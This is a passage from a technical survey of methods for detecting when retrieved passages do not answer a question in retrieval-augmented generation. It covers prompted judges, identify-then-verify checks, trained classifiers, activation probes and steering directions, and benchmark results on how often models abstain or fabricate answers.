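| SURE-RAG | 0.90 |

The table supports the case against simple pooling, but SURE-RAG looks weaker than its top score suggests. The search score came from how the researchers built the test, so a live system would not have it. Replacing it with an ordinary keyword score gave 0.83. Without the original search score, SURE-RAG did worse than a model that received the question, the draft and all the passages together. Its remaining advantage is that a developer can inspect the scores behind each decision.

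GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the other methods had trained on cases built the same way as the test cases, while GPT-4o made one call and gave its label without writing out any reasoning. On HaluBench, a separate set of answers labeled for faithfulness to their context, the order reversed, with GPT-4o scoring 0.74 at finding unfaithful answers and SURE-RAG 0.33. Qiu and colleagues conclude that checking sufficiency and finding hallucinations are distinct problems. They also mention that SURE-RAG may have scored lower because it was trained only on HotpotQA material and did not adapt to longer answers on other subjects.

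### Asking what is missing

A judge that replies "insufficient" may have the right verdict for the wrong reason. Jain and Garimella therefore ask a model which fact is missing, then check whether that fact really is absent. They call the method identify-then-verify. It has four steps:

1. **Ask five times.** Llama 3.1 8B names the information that the context lacks. A random element in its word choice makes the five replies differ.
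2. **Find the most typical reply.** A program turns each reply $h_i$ into an embedding $e_i$ and picks the reply that is most similar, on average, to the other four:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h_i}\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

3. **Stop if there is no agreement.** If no reply is similar enough to the others, the program can label the context insufficient.
4. **Check the claim.** GPT-4o searches the context for the supposedly missing information. If it finds the information, the context counts as sufficient. Otherwise it counts as insufficient.

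The repetition matters because the model's reply can change from run to run. For example, one question was how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and the text said that its 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The model rated this sufficient in one run, but in another it reasonably noted that the figure might include other income. The number of such disagreements rose most sharply from one run to two and leveled off after four.

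Jain and Garimella compared the method with Joren and colleagues' judge and with a prompt that tells the model to answer or else reply "unanswerable". They first removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without any context, including more than half of those in HotpotQA. The table gives accuracy on eight of the eleven sets.

| Test set | Single judge | Answer or decline | Identify-then-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
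| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 87.8% | 85.9% | 89.3% |
| Musique, with unanswerable questions | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| BBC news | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 61.8% | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Reddit posts | 59.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |

The first two columns roughly compare the two designs from the start of this section. The separate judge was more accurate on five of the eleven sets, and the answer-or-decline prompt on six.

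Identify-then-verify gained the most on BBC, Yelp and Reddit questions, many of which ask for reasons or explanations. These sets are small, at 158 to 301 questions each. The method did much worse than the single judge on SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval, a test of whether models stay faithful to their context. Jain and Garimella attribute this to the final check, which accepted reasonable inferences where the tests require explicit statements. When they told GPT-4o to require an explicit match, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval.

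There are two reasons to discount that improvement. The FaithEval questions used in the paper all lack an answer in the context, so a judge that always replied "insufficient" would score 100%. The paper also reports results for the stricter version only on the two sets where the lenient one had failed, so we don't know how many answerable questions the stricter one would reject on other sets.

Strictness doesn't explain some of the lenient version's errors either. One question asks who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The test's creators had deleted a sentence describing the lines as government-owned, which left a list of the companies that run trains. GPT-4o inferred that the companies own or control the lines and called the context sufficient. This inference gives the wrong owner, though Jain and Garimella present it as reasonable.

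If a model can name what the context is missing, a system can search for it. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that searches repeatedly until it has sufficient context.

#### Making the judge quote its evidence

A developer can also check the opposite verdict, "sufficient", by requiring the judge to quote the text it relied on. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, did this for 135 questions about Mexican financial regulation whose retrieved passages had all met a minimum similarity score. Language model agents compared the passages with the reference answer and quoted the supporting text. A program then confirmed that every quotation appeared in the passages word for word.

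No quotation can show that a fact is missing, so a second agent tried to overturn each finding of a missing fact, but it overturned none. Some of the facts needed for the answer were missing for 35 of the 135 questions, and all of them were missing for 22 of those 35. An earlier change to the same system had raised the number of questions that passed the similarity score from 25 to 44 out of 50, but only one more question had gained passages containing the answer.

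No regulatory expert has checked these labels. The agents could also see how other models had answered, and two agents may make the same mistake. An exact quotation proves that the text exists, but a judge can still quote a sentence that does not answer the question. Because the agents worked from reference answers, the procedure is suited to auditing a test set, though a live system could still use the quotation check.

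### When the passage is false

In Setiawan's study, models prompted to abstain did so almost perfectly when the answer was missing, but failed to do so when a passage contained a wrong answer. The title's claim that prompted abstention fails applies only to the second case.

Setiawan drew 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and gave every model the same questions with different sets of five passages:

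- **Supportive:** every passage comes from the question's known sources.
- **Degraded:** three passages come from those sources, and two are close matches without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five are close matches without the answer.
- **Misleading:** one source passage has a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four are close matches without the answer.

For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", a program replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with "Anne Archer" in the passage and left the surrounding biography unchanged. The program could make a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Setiawan counted any answer given with a misleading context as a failure, even a correct one.

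The models were Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with no further training. Each ran under five policies. Three used a single prompt, which told the model either to use only the context, to use only the context and abstain if it was insufficient, or to reason about sufficiency before deciding whether to answer. The other two added a second call in which the model answered from memory. In the memory check, the system abstained if the model was fairly confident in its remembered answer and that answer differed from the one based on the context. In the entailment check, it abstained if a separate model found that any passage contradicted the remembered answer.

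The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets. The last column covers questions that the model had answered correctly under the second policy, which is why that policy scores zero.

| Policy | Answered, misleading context | Answered, supportive context | Correct answers lost, supportive context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the context | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
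| Reason, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Under the second policy, 63% of the answers to misleading contexts repeated the planted error, and only 3% were correct.

These answers would misinform users, but they are not failures to detect a missing answer. A context that names Anne Archer as the singer contains enough information to answer the question, even though the answer is false, so a perfect sufficiency judge would pass it. Setiawan also concludes that the prompts test whether the information is present, and that catching a planted error requires checking whether the information is correct.

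The HotpotQA results don't separate missing information from false information. Its questions need two source passages, but the misleading context includes only one, in altered form. A model could abstain because the other passage is missing, without noticing anything false. This may be why models under the second policy answered only 14–28% of the misleading HotpotQA questions, compared with 43–74% of those from Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests instead that the replacement disturbs the chain of reasoning and makes the error easier to notice. Natural Questions better tests whether models notice false information, and the models did worse on it.

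Setiawan also concludes that step-by-step reasoning adds little, but the experiment did not test this fairly. The required format made the models choose "answer" or "abstain" before writing any reasoning. Asking for the reasoning first might work better, though even good reasoning about sufficiency would not reveal that Anne Archer is the wrong singer.

The two memory-based checks caught more of the planted errors because they compared the context with an outside source, the model's memory. That source was unreliable, since the models answered only 12% of the altered questions correctly from memory. A confident but wrong memory could therefore cause a correct passage to be rejected, and the memory check discarded about half of the correct answers. If the memory matched the planted error, the entailment check accepted the error.

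Such checks are even less suitable for new or private documents, where a disagreement often means that the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. Setiawan recommends looking for evidence elsewhere, such as a second, independent search or agreement among several retrieved passages.

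## Trained classifiers, from question vectors to hidden states

A classifier trained on labeled examples can require much less compute than a prompted judge. It also outputs a number instead of a word, so a developer can make it stricter or more lenient by changing the threshold. The classifiers that require the least compute use only the question and some statistics of the collection. Others process the question together with the retrieved passages. Probes use the activations that a language model produces while it processes both. All of these classifiers may learn quirks of their training examples, so the most informative tests use questions from a different source than the training data.

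### A gate that uses only the question

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues designed a gate that checks each question before the system answers it. Setting it up takes four steps:

1. An embedding model turns every document in the collection into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these vectors vary most. The program keeps the top 200.
3. From these, it selects $m$ directions. They are either the ones with the most variance or the ones that best separate in-domain from out-of-domain training questions.
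4. The program projects each training question onto the selected directions. If $e_q$ is the question's vector and the rows of $P$ are the directions, the result is $e'_q=e_qP^\top$, a list of $m$ numbers.

A new question goes through the same projection. The simplest rule then classifies it by majority vote among the training questions inside a ball around it. If the ball is empty, the question counts as out-of-domain. Logistic regression instead learns a weight for each of the $m$ numbers and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

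The researchers tested the gate on four datasets covering 16 domains, with a separate gate for each domain. The out-of-domain questions came from the other domains, in equal numbers. The table gives the accuracy of two versions of the gate and two standard baselines. One baseline classifies each question by a vote among its nearest training questions, using all 768 dimensions. The other, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a question is from the center of the in-domain questions, allowing for their spread.

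| Method | Average dimensions | COVID-19 | Substance use | StackExchange | MS MARCO | 4chan messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 13 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 91.3% | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Logistic regression | 125 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| Nearest neighbors | 768 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.8% | 93.5% | 70.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 768 | 99.0% | 80.0% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 76.1% |

The gate is accurate when the other questions are about an unrelated subject, but so is the plain nearest-neighbor vote. Using fewer dimensions also saves little time, since the ball rule takes about 18 microseconds per question and the nearest-neighbor vote about 27. A call to GPT-4o takes 3.2 seconds, so most of the time saved comes from not calling a language model.

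The last column is a harder test, using 201 messages that users of the forum 4chan sent to a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot and that the researchers labeled by hand. Three other methods all scored 76.6%, as they would if each flagged every message and 154 of the 201 were out-of-domain. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues do report that most of the test questions fell outside the boundaries their neighborhood rules had learned.

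Another test compared a version of the gate with GPT-4o on 150 rephrased COVID-19 questions and 150 questions from 4chan. The gate accepted 134 of the COVID-19 questions and rejected 48 from 4chan, while GPT-4o accepted 126 and rejected 89. The gate may have done somewhat better than these counts suggest, because some of the raw 4chan questions were answerable from the collection and the paper does not mention relabeling these 150. The questions the gate accepted also received more relevant answers than the ones it rejected.

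#### Why near misses get through

The gate's input does not include any passages, so it can classify a question only by its topic. The question about copper horse armor has almost the same vector as one about iron horse armor, which the old Minecraft wiki answers. Its nearest neighbors would therefore be in-domain questions, and a neighborhood vote would accept it.

Adding a page on copper horse armor to the wiki would make the question answerable, but it would barely change the principal components and would not change the question's vector at all. This kind of gate can't detect that the question has become answerable, however well a developer trains it.

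The ELOQ questions would probably cause the same trouble, since most of them are close enough to their source article to retrieve it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did not test questions this close to the documents. Their gate is good for keeping cooking questions away from a vaccine chatbot, but the system needs another detector for vaccine questions that its documents don't answer.

### Classifiers that process the question with the passages

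Programs built for SQuAD 2.0 offered an early way to compare a question with a passage. These programs, known as readers, answer by selecting a span of words from the passage. They also give a score to the option that the passage has no answer. Let $a(s)$ be the score of span $s$ and $a_d(\varnothing)$ the no-answer score for passage $d$. The margin for a set of passages $E$ is

$$M(q,E)=\max_{d\in E}\left[\max_{s\in d}a(s)-a_d(\varnothing)\right].$$

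A high margin means that at least one passage contains a span that the reader strongly prefers to "no answer".

Chen and colleagues trained a small reader of this type and measured how often it scored a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one built from the same example. Guessing would score 0.5. The reader averaged 0.695 over six datasets, ranging from 0.904 on one to 0.508 on NeoQA, a set of invented news stories. In NeoQA, deleting the needed fact leaves many other names and dates that look like answers. The margin also depends on the single best passage, so it cannot show whether two passages together answer the question about the birth year of *Parasite*'s director.

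Corrective RAG (2024) instead grades each passage for relevance and can search the web when the grades are poor. Its evaluator has 770 million parameters. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the evaluator averaged 0.632, with a range of 0.549 to 0.794. High relevance grades are therefore weak evidence that the answer is present.

#### An adapter for a larger model

A developer can also train a language model only to judge answerability. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes such a classifier from IBM, an adapter for the company's open model Granite 3.2 8B.

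The adapter uses LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed. For a weight matrix $W$, it trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W+BA$ in place of $W$. This adapter has a rank of 32, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. When the prompt contains a special marker, the adapted model outputs "answerable" or "unanswerable". Developers can restore the original model by switching the adapter off.

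IBM trained the classifier on conversations about government documents, some written by people and some by a model. Another language model checked the labels. The tests used SQuAD 2.0 and MT-RAG, IBM's set of multi-turn conversations.

| Test | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 68.0% | 87.2% |
| MT-RAG, supplied documents | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| MT-RAG subset, five retrieved passages | 37% | 88% |
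| The same subset, Granite without the adapter | 8% | 97% |

The adapter did best on MT-RAG with the supplied documents, perhaps partly because its training documents came from one of MT-RAG's collections. With five retrieved passages per question, which is closer to how a deployed system works, it caught only 37% of the unanswerable questions, but Granite without the adapter declined just 8%. Judging from the published scores, about 64% of the adapter's flags were right.

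Danilevsky and colleagues do not explain why the catch rate fell from 89% to 37%. The retrieved passages may come closer than the supplied documents to answering the questions, without actually doing so, but the subset may also contain different questions. Either way, a developer should test such a classifier on the output of the actual search. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a variant of the adapter that needs less computation because it reuses what the base model has already computed for the conversation.

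### Probing a model's hidden states

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state or activation. In the later layers, the last token's vector can contain information about the whole prompt, including how the question relates to the passages.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on questions with known labels, saves one of these vectors for each question, and fits a small classifier to them. With logistic regression, the probability that a question with hidden state $h$ is unanswerable is

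$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the only things that training changes. The language model itself stays fixed. If it also writes the answers, a probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. But the developer needs access to the hidden states, which companies that offer their models only through an interface do not usually provide.

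Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used this method on three open models in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They trained each probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's vector for the first token of the reply. The table shows F1 for finding unanswerable questions with Flan-T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. The last row is calculated from the class sizes in the test sets.

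| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, plain prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Probe, plain prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Model's replies, prompt that mentions unanswerable questions | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Probe on the first layer | 40.1 | 23.0 | 47.4 |
| Flagging every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

Comparing the first two rows shows that the model answered nearly everything with the plain prompt, even though its hidden states contained enough information to separate most of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones.

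The third row makes the probe less impressive as a detector, because the model's own replies did about as well once the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. However, this hint lowered the quality of answers to answerable questions by an average of 8.3 points across the three models.

Slobodkin and colleagues used the first layer as a baseline because its vectors contain nothing yet about the surrounding text. This baseline is weak, since on all three sets the first-layer probe did worse than flagging every question as unanswerable. For Natural Questions, where more than two-thirds of the test questions are unanswerable, even the full probe's 86.1 is only a few points better than flagging everything.

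#### The ELOQ probe

Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues took the vector from a different token. Llama and Mistral models reserve some tokens for future use, so training has given these tokens no meaning. The researchers appended one to the end of the prompt and fed its last-layer vector into a two-layer network. They trained the network on most of ELOQ's automatically labeled questions and tested it on the 216 questions that people had checked.

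For all three models, the probe was more accurate than asking the model directly. A probe on the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, was about as accurate as prompting Llama 3.1 70B. The reserved token was probably not essential, since the ordinary end-of-text token gave similar results. The choice of model does seem to matter, because a probe on GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, did no better than guessing.

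The same study also tested a classifier that received separate embeddings of the question and the document. It did worse than every other method. This fits with the limits of the question-only gate, which also compresses the question into a vector without comparing it with the text.

The probe's lead over prompting may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The direct prompt was the ELOQ filter prompt, which is about unfamiliar names rather than missing answers. The probe was also trained on thousands of questions produced the same way as the test questions, so it could have learned how ELOQ's out-of-scope questions tend to be worded. A fairer comparison would use a prompt about answerability and questions from another source.

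### One direction for missing answers

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a single direction in a model's activations that separates the two kinds of question. Instead of fitting thousands of weights, they subtracted one average from another. Let $h^{(j)}_{\ell,p}$ be the activation for question $j$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$. With $M$ unanswerable questions, $U$, and $N$ answerable ones, $A$, the candidate direction is

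$$v_{\ell,p}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\in U}h^{(j)}_{\ell,p}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in A}h^{(i)}_{\ell,p}.$$

The positions are those of the formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate, so the researchers needed a way to choose among them.

They chose by steering. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. For each candidate, they added $v_{\ell,p}$ to the model's activations at that layer and position, let the model continue, and recorded the probability $p_i$ that its next token would be the start of the word "unanswerable". The steering score is the average log-odds over $K$ validation questions:

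$$\psi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The candidate with the highest score wins. In their experiments, the winner was always near the middle of the model.

To classify a new question, the program scales the winning direction $v$ to unit length, giving $\hat v$, and computes the score $\phi=h\cdot\hat v$. It labels the question unanswerable if $\phi$ exceeds a threshold. Lavi and colleagues used validation questions to choose the threshold that came closest to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms.

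#### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have only two numbers. Two answerable questions have activations $(1,4)$ and $(3,2)$, with a mean of $(2,3)$. Two unanswerable ones have $(4,6)$ and $(6,8)$, with a mean of $(5,7)$. The direction is therefore

$$v=(5,7)-(2,3)=(3,4),\qquad \hat v=\frac{(3,4)}{5}=(0.6,\,0.8).$$

The activation $(4,6)$ scores $0.6\times4+0.8\times6=7.2$. A threshold of 5.5 separates all four questions.

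Now suppose that a second dataset has longer passages, and that this shifts every activation by $(-3,-2)$.

| Question | First dataset | Score | Second dataset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | (1, 4) | 3.8 | (−2, 2) | 0.4 |
| Answerable | (3, 2) | 3.4 | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| Unanswerable | (4, 6) | 7.2 | (1, 4) | 3.8 |
| Unanswerable | (6, 8) | 10.0 | (3, 6) | 6.6 |

The old threshold of 5.5 now misses one of the two unanswerable questions, but the direction still ranks the questions correctly, and a threshold of 2 would perfectly separate the answerable from the unanswerable. A detector can therefore fail on new data because its direction is wrong or only because its threshold is. Only the threshold is easy to fix, and fixing it still requires some labeled questions from the new source.

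### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Lavi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and Musique. They compared their direction with a logistic regression probe like the one in Slobodkin and colleagues' study. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, logistic regression caught about 87% of the unanswerable questions, compared with about 83% for the direction.

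The order reversed on unseen datasets, where recall fell by an average of 30.2% for logistic regression but only 7.4% for the direction. This is probably because logistic regression can use any feature that helps on the training set, including ones specific to that set, whereas the direction is a difference between two averages and is less able to fit such features.

Recall alone exaggerates the direction's advantage. On macro-F1, which counts both classes, the direction was 1.8–11.9% better on three of the four unseen datasets and 8.4–12.2% worse on Musique.

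The researchers then reset the direction's threshold using validation questions from each new dataset, which brought its average performance to within 2.6% of a direction derived from that dataset. So, as in the example above, the direction carried over better than its threshold did. But they did not reset the logistic regression probe's threshold, and doing so might also have recovered much of the probe's loss.

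A newer study suggests that a probe's ranking of questions carries over fairly well to a different dataset. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained logistic regression probes on six recent open models, including Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They measured AUC, which depends on how a probe ranks the questions, not on a threshold. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 0.84–0.90 on Musique, and probes trained on Musique scored 0.77–0.90 on SQuAD 2.0. Scores were higher on the training set, where the average for each model was 0.94–0.98.

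The wording of the questions does not explain these scores. The version of Musique used here includes each question twice, once with sufficient passages and once with a necessary passage replaced by a close match. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48 on it, no better than guessing.

#### What a bad threshold does

Kamiński and colleagues also used probes to decide whether a model should answer. They tested the probes on four datasets. Two contain math problems, some of which lack necessary information. The other two are SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, which includes questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. The researchers trained the probe for each dataset only on the other three, so the training data for the SQuAD 2.0 probe had no examples in which a passage lacked the answer.

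In the two models examined most closely, the probes' threshold flagged too many of the math problems (94–99%) and too few of the SQuAD questions (none). The table shows how often each of the four models correctly answered an answerable question or declined an unanswerable one.

| Model | No detector | Probe | One-line instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37.8% | 58.9% | 63.6% |
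| Granite 4.1 8B | 37.8% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 42.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 31.5% | 51.5% | 58.2% |

A one-line instruction beat the probe in every model. The probes' rankings within each dataset were still mostly better than chance, so better thresholds would help. But when Kamiński and colleagues tried a range of thresholds in two of the models, no single threshold for all four datasets made the probe perform as well as the instruction. They recommend against deploying their probes as a safeguard.

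When a user revealed a task bit by bit over several messages, probes trained on single questions usually classified the information as complete one or two messages too early. A probe for a RAG chatbot whose users ask follow-up questions would need to be trained on examples that include them.

#### Other kinds of unanswerable question

Lavi and colleagues also tested their directions on SelfAware and on CREPE, the set of questions with false presuppositions. With new thresholds, F1 was 71–79 on SelfAware but only 59–62 on CREPE. The weak CREPE result is somewhat reassuring, because a false premise is a different problem from a missing answer.

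The SelfAware result is hard to interpret. Its answerable questions come from ordinary trivia sets, while its unanswerable ones were collected separately, so the two groups are worded differently. Kamiński and colleagues found that word counts alone give an AUC of 0.94 on SelfAware. A direction could do well there by responding to philosophical language, even if it doesn't represent unanswerability in general. They also tested whether models represent missing information separately from questions that nobody can answer, but the result changed with the layer and the method of analysis, and they didn't reach a conclusion.

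#### Sparse autoencoders

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tests another way to find a general signal. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, which here has about 131,000 entries. It is trained without answerability labels. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept, and one of them might be "this question has no answer here".

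The researchers used 2,000 SQuAD questions to find the features of Google's Gemma 2 that best predicted answerability. The best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for an ordinary linear probe.

The probe and the features both gave uneven results on other datasets. A few features matched the probe on questions written in the style of SQuAD but did poorly on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ3L. Both methods did well on equations with an undefined variable. Combining several features improved accuracy only on SQuAD, and features chosen on BoolQ3L were mostly much worse on other datasets. The dictionary contained good features for BoolQ3L and some other sets, but the search on SQuAD did not find them.

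Failure on the celebrity test should not count against either method. In this test, an article mentions a person without giving their age, and the question is whether the model can supply it. The labels depend on whether the person is famous, and therefore on the model's parametric knowledge. A detector that used only the text would correctly classify every question as unanswerable.

### Combining several scores

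Each method fails on different data, so Chen and colleagues combined three of them in a detector called RINSE. The first is the no-answer margin. The second splits the question into short overlapping pieces and checks whether some passage covers each piece. The third uses a difference-in-means direction much like the one in Lavi and colleagues' study, but takes it from a separate model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so RINSE works with any answering model, including one whose hidden states are not available.

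Larger sets of passages tend to get higher scores, so RINSE corrects for their number. If part $r$ gives the raw score $h_r$, the total for question $q$ and passages $E$ is

$$s(q,E)=\sum_r\frac{h_r(q,E)-c_r(|E|)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $c_r(|E|)$ is the score expected for that number of passages, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ gives each part equal weight.

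RINSE ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones 83.7% of the time, even though Chen and colleagues trained its combined score without examples from the dataset being tested. The best single part of that score averaged 75.8%. RINSE took about 37 milliseconds per question.

It also beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 78.4% with Joren and colleagues' sufficiency prompt, but the measure favors RINSE. GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, so it often gave the same verdict on both sides of a pair, and each tie counted as half right. Ties made up 26–57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. If they made up 40% overall, a score of 78.4% would mean that GPT-6 Luna was right on about 97% of the other pairs.

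Some of RINSE's success also comes from superficial cues. On IIRC, a set of questions about incomplete Wikipedia text, choosing the larger set of passages scored 89.1%. When Chen and colleagues kept only pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE's score on IIRC fell from 92.6% to 77.3%, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's. On real search results, where every set had five passages, RINSE scored 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna 80.0%.

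RINSE did well in the ranking test but was not a strong gate. Chen and colleagues placed it in front of 12 open models that already had an instruction to decline, with a threshold set on the training data. The share of insufficient cases that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. Gating is harder than the ranking test because a gate has to apply one threshold to unrelated questions, while the ranking test compares two versions of the same example.

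### Does the model know that the answer is missing?

Researchers often describe a successful probe as evidence that a model knows more than its replies suggest. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which describes probes of reasoning models as they work on unsolvable math problems, makes that claim in its title.

A successful probe shows only that a simple function of the hidden states can separate questions the documents cover from questions they don't. This isn't trivial, because word counts can't do the same on the better test sets. But the researcher supplied the labels, and the probe learned which combination of thousands of numbers matches them, so the model may contain this information without using it when it writes a reply.

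To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes. Slobodkin and colleagues edited the activations of one model, Flan-UL2, to remove the information that a linear probe could use. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 of the model's own replies at recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while the quality of its answers to answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8. This is good evidence that the model was using at least part of what the probe had found.

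When Lavi and colleagues added a large multiple of their direction to the activations, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction clearly affects whether a model abstains, but the experiment does not show that it represents the absence of an answer in the passage. A direction that only pushed the model toward the word "unanswerable" could produce the same results, and the researchers had selected this one for that effect.

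The direction seems to do more than control refusal. It separates answerable from unanswerable questions even without steering, and it detects unanswerable questions that the model goes on to answer. Perhaps the activations represent both whether the evidence is sufficient and a tendency to abstain, and the direction mixes them. Kamiński and colleagues ran no steering experiments and make no causal claim about their probes.

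Lavi and colleagues also examined 100 of their detector's errors on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions. They concluded that in 26 cases the detector was right and the dataset's label was wrong. In another 12, the answer appeared in the passage but with no clear link to the question. They attributed the error to the direction itself in 53 cases.

The 26% is the share of the detector's apparent errors that were due to wrong labels, not the share of all labels that are wrong. If the detector disagrees with about 16% of the labels, as its scores on familiar datasets suggest, then these wrong labels would affect roughly 4% of the questions. Correcting only these would raise its score by about four points, but the researchers checked only the cases where the detector disagreed with the label. Some labels that it matched must be wrong too, and correcting those would lower the score.

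## What benchmarks show about current models

A system that declined every question would come first on a test with only unanswerable questions. The table uses the full Minecraft test to compare such a system with Gemma 4 31B, the open Google model that abstained on the copper horse armor question.

| System | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Declines every question | 100% | 0% |
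| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% |

A test with only answerable questions can't show whether a model can detect that an answer is missing. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues asked older models whether any of ten passages answered a question. Llama 2 70B answered yes for every answerable English question in the sample, but also for 97.6% of the unanswerable ones.

Premise denials, responses that reject an assumption in the question, need a separate count from abstentions. In the Minecraft test, Thakur and colleagues found that Command A, a model from Cohere, abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models abstained on 35.1%. Counting premise denials as abstentions would raise the scores to 72.0% and 73.9%, even though Qwen3.5 often gave the player the false answer that a real item did not exist.

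A single number can hide these differences. Let $a$ be the share of answerable questions that a model attempts and $c$ the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. The balanced F1 that Thakur and colleagues report then simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2a}{2+a-c}.$$

A balanced F1 of 0.70 is a poor result because a system that answers every question scores 0.67. A system that declines every question scores 0.

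### Twenty-seven models on the Minecraft test

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on all 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions under three conditions: no retrieval, one search that returned five passages, or that search plus up to two more if the model judged the passages insufficient. Thirteen of the models can run with or without "thinking" (writing out their reasoning before they reply). Counting those models twice gives 40 configurations. The table shows the averages, and its third row is calculated from the first two.

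| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search more than tripled the abstention rate. The increase was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 configurations, and none had a significant decrease. On average, the configurations still produced fabricated answers to three in ten unanswerable questions.

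The averages cover a very wide range of models. The next table gives results with one search. "Accuracy" covers answerable questions and counts a refusal as zero. The balanced F1 in the last two rows is calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable | Attempted answerable | Accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% | 90.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% | 85.9 |
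| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no thinking | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% | 69.4 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 56.5 |
| A system that always answers | 0% | 100% | – | 66.7 |

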